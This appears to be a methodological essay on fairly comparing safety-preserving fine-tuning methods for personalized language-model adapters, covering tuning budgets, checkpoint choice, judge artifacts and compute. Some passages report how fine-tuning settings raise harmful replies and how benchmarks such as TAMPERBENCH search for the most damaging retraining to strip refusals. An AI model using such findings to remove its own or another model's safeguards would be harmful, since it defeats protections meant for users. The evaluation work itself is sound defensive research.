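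Wilms and Heitz's experiment also shows a clear base-model effect. On income data, their method's curve dominated that of a method that works during training. At the most accurate point on each curve, both methods should treat the groups alike, yet theirs was still more accurate. They point out that the use of group information can't explain this difference. The competing method approximated the best threshold less well.

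*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on artificial data designed to protect privacy. Postprocessing generally gave the best trade-offs, but one of its three versions was unreliable. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested group thresholds, a form of postprocessing. On photographs of faces, these beat other fairness methods on both accuracy and fairness. On hate speech in tweets, thresholds chosen for accuracy cut the gap between men and women from 21.4 to 8.45 points and lowered accuracy from 89.8 to 88.5 percent. A penalty during training left a gap of 13.2 points but kept accuracy at 89.1 percent, so neither method was better on both measures. Delaney and colleagues attribute the weaker result on text to the small number of hateful examples, which made the thresholds hard to estimate.

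### A counterpart for personalized models

A similar test for per-user adaptation might work as follows. This is an inference from Cruz and Hardt's study, not a published procedure.

1. Start every method from the same reference model and give it the same users' data.
2. Run each method again with its safety constraint removed, and measure fit.
3. Put one common output filter on every model from both sets of runs, and sweep its threshold.
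4. Compare the resulting curves on held-out choices and harmful requests.

The unconstrained runs show how much of a method's fit comes from its general training recipe. If method X reaches a fit of 0.80 without its constraint and method Y reaches 0.72, the 0.08 difference comes from something other than how they protect safety, perhaps a better learning rate or a larger adapter. The common filter lets us compare the models at similar levels of safety.

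Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unconstrained adapter P has a fit of 0.70 and a safety of 0.90, while a constrained adapter Q has a fit of 0.66 and a safety of 0.97. P has better fit and Q has better safety, so neither dominates. The filter is the same as in the earlier invented example. At the looser threshold, its false-alarm rate is 1 percent and its miss rate is 20 percent. At the stricter threshold, these rates are 6 percent and 5 percent.

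| Adapter | Filter | Fit | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, unconstrained | None | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| P, unconstrained | Looser | 0.693 | 0.980 |
| P, unconstrained | Stricter | 0.658 | 0.995 |
| Q, constrained | None | 0.660 | 0.970 |
| Q, constrained | Looser | 0.653 | 0.994 |

P with the looser filter dominates Q with no filter, but the comparison is uneven because the filter could be applied to Q too. P with the stricter filter also dominates Q with the looser one, but only by half a point of fit and a tenth of a point of safety, which is effectively a tie. In this example, Q's special training adds no measurable benefit for a developer who already has the filter.

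### Where the analogy breaks

Cruz and Hardt could undo any method's constraint because each decision came from a single score, and moving a threshold did not change that score. No single risk score determines a language model's replies. The filter's score comes from a separate classifier, so the curve partly measures that classifier's quality. If the filter recognizes one adapter's unsafe replies more easily, the comparison will favor that adapter. Repeating the comparison with a second filter would help detect this.

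Removing the constraint is also harder with a training penalty than with SafeLoRA or CSULoRA, which let the developer keep the unedited adapter. Training with a penalty produces no unedited adapter. Retraining with the penalty weight set to zero usually gives an ordinary LoRA adapter, which would be the same for every penalty method that shares a training recipe. Unlike unprocessing, this retraining doesn't recover what the constrained run learned.

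A developer could instead train each constrained adapter a little longer on the user's data without the penalty. Researchers who rank general language models use a similar method, called train-before-test, which gives every model the same task training before testing. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that on reasoning tasks the results depend heavily on the choice of training data. For one user's adapter, the amount of extra training would also matter, because too little might leave the constraint partly in place and too much could erase the differences between methods.

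A filter can't do everything that safer training can, because it can only let the adapter's reply through or block it. If a nurse asks about overdoses, for example, a well-trained model might explain the warning signs and treatment but leave out details that would help someone cause harm. If the test of fit contains no borderline questions like this, it will overrate the combination of an unconstrained adapter and a filter.

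The theorem about near-ideal scores doesn't apply here either. A model trained on 30 choices will be far from an ideal picture of the user, and a small LoRA adapter is a restricted kind of model, as in the second set of failures that Woodworth and colleagues describe. Cruz and Hardt's result is therefore a good reason to include a plain adapter with a filter among the baselines, but it doesn't imply that this baseline will perform best.

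### Absolute safety or change from the reference?

When two published methods start from different reference models and nobody has rerun them from a common one, readers have to choose which safety number to compare. The choice can reverse the ranking. Here is an invented pair:

| Method | Fit | Safety of reference model | Safety after adaptation | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
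| Y | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.89 | −0.01 |

X gives unsafe replies to 6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 11 percent for Y, although Y lost less safety relative to its reference model. X is the better choice for a developer choosing between the two finished models, because users interact only with the final model.

The change from the reference model instead measures how much safety each adaptation removed. This helps a developer whose reference model is already fixed and who wants to know whether personalizing it makes it less safe.

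We can't tell from Y's lower published safety score or its smaller published loss which method would work better on a third model, or even on X's reference model. A weak reference model has less safety to lose, so Y's small loss could be due to its starting point. We would have to run Y from X's reference model to find out. Y would be the better method there if it gave a safety of 0.97 at the same fit, and X would be better if Y gave 0.92.

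The same reversal can occur with a single method. In arithmetic experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, which involved no individual users, ordinary LoRA made Qwen-4B much safer and Llama-8B slightly less safe. Llama-8B still gave fewer harmful replies than Qwen-4B afterward.

The measured change also depends on the reference model. If a method begins with its own round of safety training, using the model after that round as the reference leaves out any harm the round did, such as the harm to Llama in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments.

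## Unequal tuning effort and compute

Two methods can start from the same reference model and reach the same level of safety after very different amounts of tuning. For every method, fit and safety both depend on training settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into each step) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). If a researcher tries 50 combinations of settings for a new method and only one for the baseline, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort.

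### What the learning rate does

An early example comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which used general instructions and not individual users' data. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes. Before training, 0.3 percent of the model's replies to harmful requests were highly harmful. Afterward the percentages were:

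| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.00005 | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. If someone tested a useless defense at the safest of these settings and the baseline at the most harmful one, the defense would appear to remove two-thirds of the harmful replies. But these figures don't show whether the model just learned less at the safer settings. For example, one epoch at a batch size of 128 has an eighth as many training steps as one at a batch size of 16.

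*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including arithmetic, medical questions and translation, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. On most tasks, the higher rate gave better accuracy and a larger loss of safety. The learning rate therefore acted much like a control parameter for the trade-off between accuracy and safety, although developers don't usually think of it as a safety setting. A developer who chooses it by accuracy alone, which is common practice, will tend to get the less safe model.

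Zhang and colleagues then tested their own remedy, which selects safety examples to mix into the task data. They ran it and the competing methods only at the higher rate. On Llama-3-8B, an average of 20.2 percent of replies were unsafe with no safety examples, 7.5 percent with random examples from the Aegis dataset, and 4.3 percent with examples their method chose from Aegis. Every method had the same training settings, so the comparison is fair among the methods tested, but it omits the simplest alternative, plain training at the lower rate, which would probably have been safer and less accurate.

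Some defenses are also more sensitive to the learning rate than others. Yang and colleagues varied it for AsFT and for two defenses that rely on added safety data. Those two defenses kept harmful replies low only within a narrow range of rates, while AsFT did so over a wider one. This is an advantage for a developer who can't do much tuning, but it doesn't show that AsFT is better when each defense is tuned to its best. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that harm rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005, and suggested a lower rate as a simple remedy.

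### How far a plain baseline can go

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) examines whether fine-tuning on harmless data has to damage safety. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of training steps cut unsafe replies from 16 percent to about 5 percent without any special defense. The researchers conclude that the damage often comes from poor training choices rather than an inherent trade-off. Their experiments used general datasets, not data from individual users.

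If the well-tuned models also learned their tasks as well as the others, they dominated the badly tuned ones. Tuning can therefore move a model to a better frontier, as well as along an existing one. Zhang and colleagues' results look more like movement along the frontier, since the safer learning rate was usually less accurate. The outcome presumably depends on the starting point. A learning rate that is far too high can hurt both safety and accuracy, so lowering it improves both until further reductions start to reduce accuracy.

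A new defense has to be judged against a carefully fine-tuned baseline. Cutting unsafe replies from 16 to 6 percent looks impressive beside careless fine-tuning, but careful fine-tuning might have cut them slightly further.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* also proposes a small change to training, which is to keep a running average of the weights so that part of the original model carries over into the fine-tuned one. This lowered the safety risk at comparable task performance.

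Few studies have tuned their baselines this carefully. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually run each experiment once at fixed settings because of high costs, and they have generally not explored the learning rate. Even the effect of training length is unclear. In the Alpaca experiments, the share of harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 percent after one epoch to 23.0 percent after five, but another group found that harm tended to rise with more epochs.

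### Twenty saved models for each task

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, point out that the papers introducing SafeLoRA and SaLoRA differ in the layers trained, adapter sizes, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful questions and judges. Nobody can rank the two methods from those results. To make such comparisons more reliable, they propose choosing training settings by task performance, as practitioners do, and measuring safety alongside it.

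They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion. They used five datasets, none of which represents an individual user. Alpaca has no agreed right answers, but the other four do: GSM8K (school arithmetic), Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage).

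For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, combining two adapter widths with two choices of which layers to adapt. They saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 20 checkpoints for each model-dataset pair and 400 in all, before they applied SafeLoRA. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful questions from four sources. They kept the learning rate at 0.0002, the higher of the two rates Zhang and colleagues used, so even this search did not vary a setting that may affect safety more than the ones it covered.

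Accuracy rose with training in nearly every case. Harmful replies generally increased during the first epoch or two and then declined. A study that stopped after one epoch would therefore report a greater loss of safety than one that ran the same method for five. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, Qwen-4B was safer, and only Llama-1B was less safe on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the reason for the recovery is not yet clear.

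### Which checkpoint stands for SafeLoRA?

To compare SafeLoRA, which edits an adapter after training, with ordinary LoRA, Vishnubhotla and colleagues had to pick from these checkpoints. For LoRA they took the most accurate. For SafeLoRA they reported both the most accurate checkpoint and the one with the fewest harmful replies. Each cell below gives accuracy and then harmful replies, in percent:

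| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 68.46, 6.93 | 67.78, 3.18 | 49.73, 2.50 |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 76.80, 7.03 | 81.58, 5.86 | 70.96, 5.11 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 74.07, 3.62 | 69.93, 6.72 | 67.73, 3.29 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 77.73, 5.71 | 75.93, 9.74 | 67.80, 6.57 |

In the first row, the example from the opening section, SafeLoRA loses either less than one point of accuracy or almost 19, depending on the rule for picking a checkpoint. In the second row, the most accurate SafeLoRA model dominates LoRA, but the least harmful one does not. On Science10k, Llama-8B with SafeLoRA is either worse on both measures or slightly safer but less accurate, depending on the rule. Qwen-8B with SafeLoRA is worse on both measures whichever rule we use.

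The same thing happens across all 16 combinations of model and checkable task. Counting from the published results gives:

| SafeLoRA checkpoint | SafeLoRA dominates | LoRA dominates | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Least harmful | 3 | 1 | 12 |

If models are picked by accuracy, LoRA and SafeLoRA look evenly matched, but if they are picked by harm, SafeLoRA usually looks safer and less accurate. Several of these results are practically ties. On BoolQ, LoRA dominates the most accurate Qwen-4B SafeLoRA model partly because its harm score is 0.03 points lower, although the standard error of each score is about half a point.

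The comparison also favors SafeLoRA, which gets two picks while LoRA gets one. Harm varied considerably between epochs, so another LoRA checkpoint may have been nearly as accurate as the chosen one and noticeably safer. Plotting all the checkpoints for both methods and comparing the frontiers would make a picking rule unnecessary.

Other papers have also used SafeLoRA as a baseline, usually at a single operating point. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with 10 percent harmful data, SafeLoRA reached 23.6 percent accuracy with 36.0 percent harmful replies. AsFT reached 26.0 percent accuracy with 14.4 percent harmful replies, so it dominated that version of SafeLoRA. But SafeLoRA's best threshold varies between models, and a different one might have narrowed the gap.

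### Nonsense that counts as harm

The largest safety gain in the SafeLoRA experiments is probably overstated. The judge model, Llama Guard, rated 48.74 percent of Qwen-4B's replies harmful after ordinary fine-tuning on ARC, compared with 5.75 percent for the most accurate SafeLoRA version. But ARC trains a model to answer with a single letter, and many of the fine-tuned models also gave single-letter replies to requests for help with a crime. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter gives no useful help. Some of SafeLoRA's apparent 43-point advantage may therefore come from restoring ordinary sentences.

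Vishnubhotla and colleagues detected the problem by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to a text. Harm scores tended to rise with perplexity, and the researchers recommend reporting it next to every safety score. The same mistake could easily occur with personalized models, since an adapter trained for a user who always prefers one-word answers might give one-word answers to everything.

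The choice of test also affected the safety results. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was safer than its reference model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. For Llama-1B, the share of replies that a judge called harmful often fell during training while the share that complied with the request rose. A researcher who chooses the questions or the judge after seeing the results has, in effect, run extra trials without counting them.

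### Better settings and better luck

Extra trials may find settings that really are better, but they also make a method more likely to get a high score by chance.

The earlier example of eight equally safe models, each tested on its own 200 prompts, showed the effect of chance alone. That effect grows with the number of settings tried. If each safety score has an independent error of 1.5 points and the errors follow a bell curve, the best score is too high by the following amount on average:

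| Settings tried | Best score too high by |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

A method given 20 tuning trials would appear about a point safer than an identical method given five. Testing the chosen model on new prompts removes this advantage.

Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the advantage of having found better settings. Suppose that true safety also varies between settings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of five scores is 3.9 points above the typical setting, of which 3.1 points are real and 0.8 are luck. The best of 20 scores is 6.3 points above it, of which 5.0 are real and 1.3 are luck. If two researchers tuned the same method, one with 20 trials and the other with five, the first researcher's model would still be 1.9 points safer on new prompts, on average. Careful testing could confirm that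 difference, but it would be due to the extra trials rather than a better method.

The same applies to whole frontiers. Adding a trial can move a frontier outward or leave it unchanged, but never move it inward. A frontier drawn from 100 trials will therefore usually lie above one drawn from ten, even when both use the same method.

### Results as a function of trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to make this visible. Instead of reporting only the best result, a researcher reports the best result to expect after one trial, two trials, and so on. If the researcher picked the settings at random, the trials already run are enough to estimate this:

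expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The formula works because the probability that n independent trials all score v or less is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.

Suppose method X always reaches a fit of 0.70 at the required level of safety, while method Y reaches 0.80 with one setting in five and 0.60 with the rest. Y's expected best fit is 0.64 after one trial, 0.698 after three, 0.718 after four and 0.779 after ten. X is the better choice for someone who can run up to three trials, and Y is better for everyone else. A paper that reported only the best of 50 trials would show Y well ahead.

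Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. They ran 50 random trials each of a simple logistic regression and a neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The regression did better with budgets below ten trials, and the network did better with more. They also measured budgets in time. With less than two hours, simple word vectors gave the best results. With about six hours to a day, a pretrained network with frozen weights did best, and with ten days, fine-tuning that network was better still.

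They also used published scores to estimate how much effort those scores probably took. For one paper, they estimated about 18 days of unreported computing on a graphics processor (GPU). In another case, the baselines seemed to have had too small a budget. "Default" settings may therefore be the result of many unreported trials by their inventor.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original formula is biased and found that it tends to give values that are too low. For example, if two trials score 0.60 and 0.80, the best of the two is 0.80, but the formula gives 0.75 because it allows for drawing the 0.60 trial twice. Averaging the best score over all sets of n different trials avoids this problem. The paper also provides an unbiased estimator.

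A researcher could do the same for a frontier by drawing many random subsets of n trials, computing the hypervolume of each subset with one fixed worst point, and plotting the average against n. Two methods' curves might then cross, as those of the regression and the network did.

### Tuning the defenses as well

A defense can look weaker than it is when tested at its published settings. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses meant to preserve a model's refusals through later retraining. It ran them on three models at their inventors' settings, but searched for the most damaging version of each test. Most of the defenses did little to reduce harm. The study covered deliberate and accidental retraining, not personalization.

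They then tuned two of the defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, for each model. They ran 40 trials on the undefended model to find the most damaging version of a weaker test, with little training and few harmful examples, and then searched for the defense settings that best withstood it. In this weaker test, Booster's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. In five of the six combinations of defense and model, the tuned defense also damaged general ability less than the default version did. In the stronger test, tuning hardly helped, and every version scored at least 0.82.

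Equal effort isn't always the right goal. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can keep trying, so searching for the most damaging test gives a realistic worst case. The defender's search needs more care, because a defense tuned against a fixed test may protect against little else. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for damaging tests again after tuning the defenses.

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 100 versions of each of five defenses. This search raised most of the defenses' combined scores for safety and usefulness, by up to 0.32 over the default settings.

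### Counting the runs

The compute needed for fair tuning grows quickly when every user has a separate adapter. Suppose a researcher tries ten constraint strengths and five learning rates, with three random seeds for each combination. A training penalty requires a new run for every combination and seed, or 150 runs per user. An output filter requires only 15, because its threshold can be changed without retraining.

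At ten minutes a run, the penalty takes 25 hours of computing per user and the filter takes 2.5, or 2,500 and 250 hours for 100 users. Testing each trained adapter on 300 harmful requests adds 45,000 replies per user for the penalty and 4,500 for the filter.

Some runs also take more compute than others, which counting runs alone would hide. SafeGrad, for example, computes a safety gradient as well as a task gradient at every step, so a run could take about twice as long as plain fine-tuning. The difference was even larger in Cruz and Hardt's study, where some fairness methods took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the plain model.

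The three seeds should count toward the compute used, but the researcher should average their results instead of choosing the best one. The seeds are meant to show how much results vary between runs, and keeping only the best would give each setting two more chances to do well by luck.

### Equal trials, equal compute or equal cost per user

Researchers could reasonably call a comparison fair if each method got the same number of trials, the same amount of computing, or the same cost per user. These standards can favor different methods. Consider three invented ones, measured in units of one plain training run:

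- a training penalty, at 2 units per trial
- plain training with an output filter, at 1 unit per trial
- a shared model that costs 1,000 units to train once for everyone, and then 1 unit per trial for each user.

The number of trials that each method gets for one user depends on the standard:

| Standard | Penalty | Plain with filter | Shared model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 trials each | 30 | 30 | 30 |
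| 30 units in total, one user | 15 | 30 | None |
| 30 units per user, 100 users | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 units per user, 1,000 users | 15 | 30 | 29 |

Giving every method the same number of trials favors those whose runs use more compute, because the extra compute isn't counted. In the first row, the penalty uses 60 units, the filter 30 and the shared model 1,030. This standard also favors methods with few settings, since 20 random trials explore two settings far more thoroughly than six. It doesn't specify whether each threshold counts as a trial. If thresholds count, the filter loses its main advantage. If they don't, the filter gets hundreds of operating points from each trained adapter, while the penalty gets one.

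Equal compute budgets favor runs that use little compute and adjustments that need no retraining. That seems right when compute limits the developer. It can be unfair to a method that needs a lot of compute up front, like the shared model. A budget of 30 units is too small to start the shared model, although it may need the least compute overall for a company with a million users.

Comparing methods at equal compute per user spreads the initial compute across all users, so it favors shared methods more as the number of users grows. The result therefore holds only for the stated number of users. The compute per user should also include running the system, because a filter has to check every reply for as long as the service operates, while a penalty adds no compute after training.

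A developer choosing a system will probably care most about cost per user. A plot of performance against trials or computing time supports the claim that one method's frontier lies above another's better than results at a single budget do, because a researcher could choose the budget at which a favorite wins. Even then, the comparison may be unequal, because inventors know which range of settings suits their own method, and 20 trials in a badly chosen range are less useful than five in a good one.

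No amount of tuning can make up for a lack of data about the user. As noted earlier, a developer with only 30 choices from a user can hardly tell neighboring settings apart, so more trials mostly raise the chance that a setting wins by luck. It makes more sense to choose the learning rate and adapter size once, on a separate group of users with plenty of data, and to vary only the constraint strength for each new user. That would also reduce the number of runs the penalty needs from 150 per user to ten, with one seed each.
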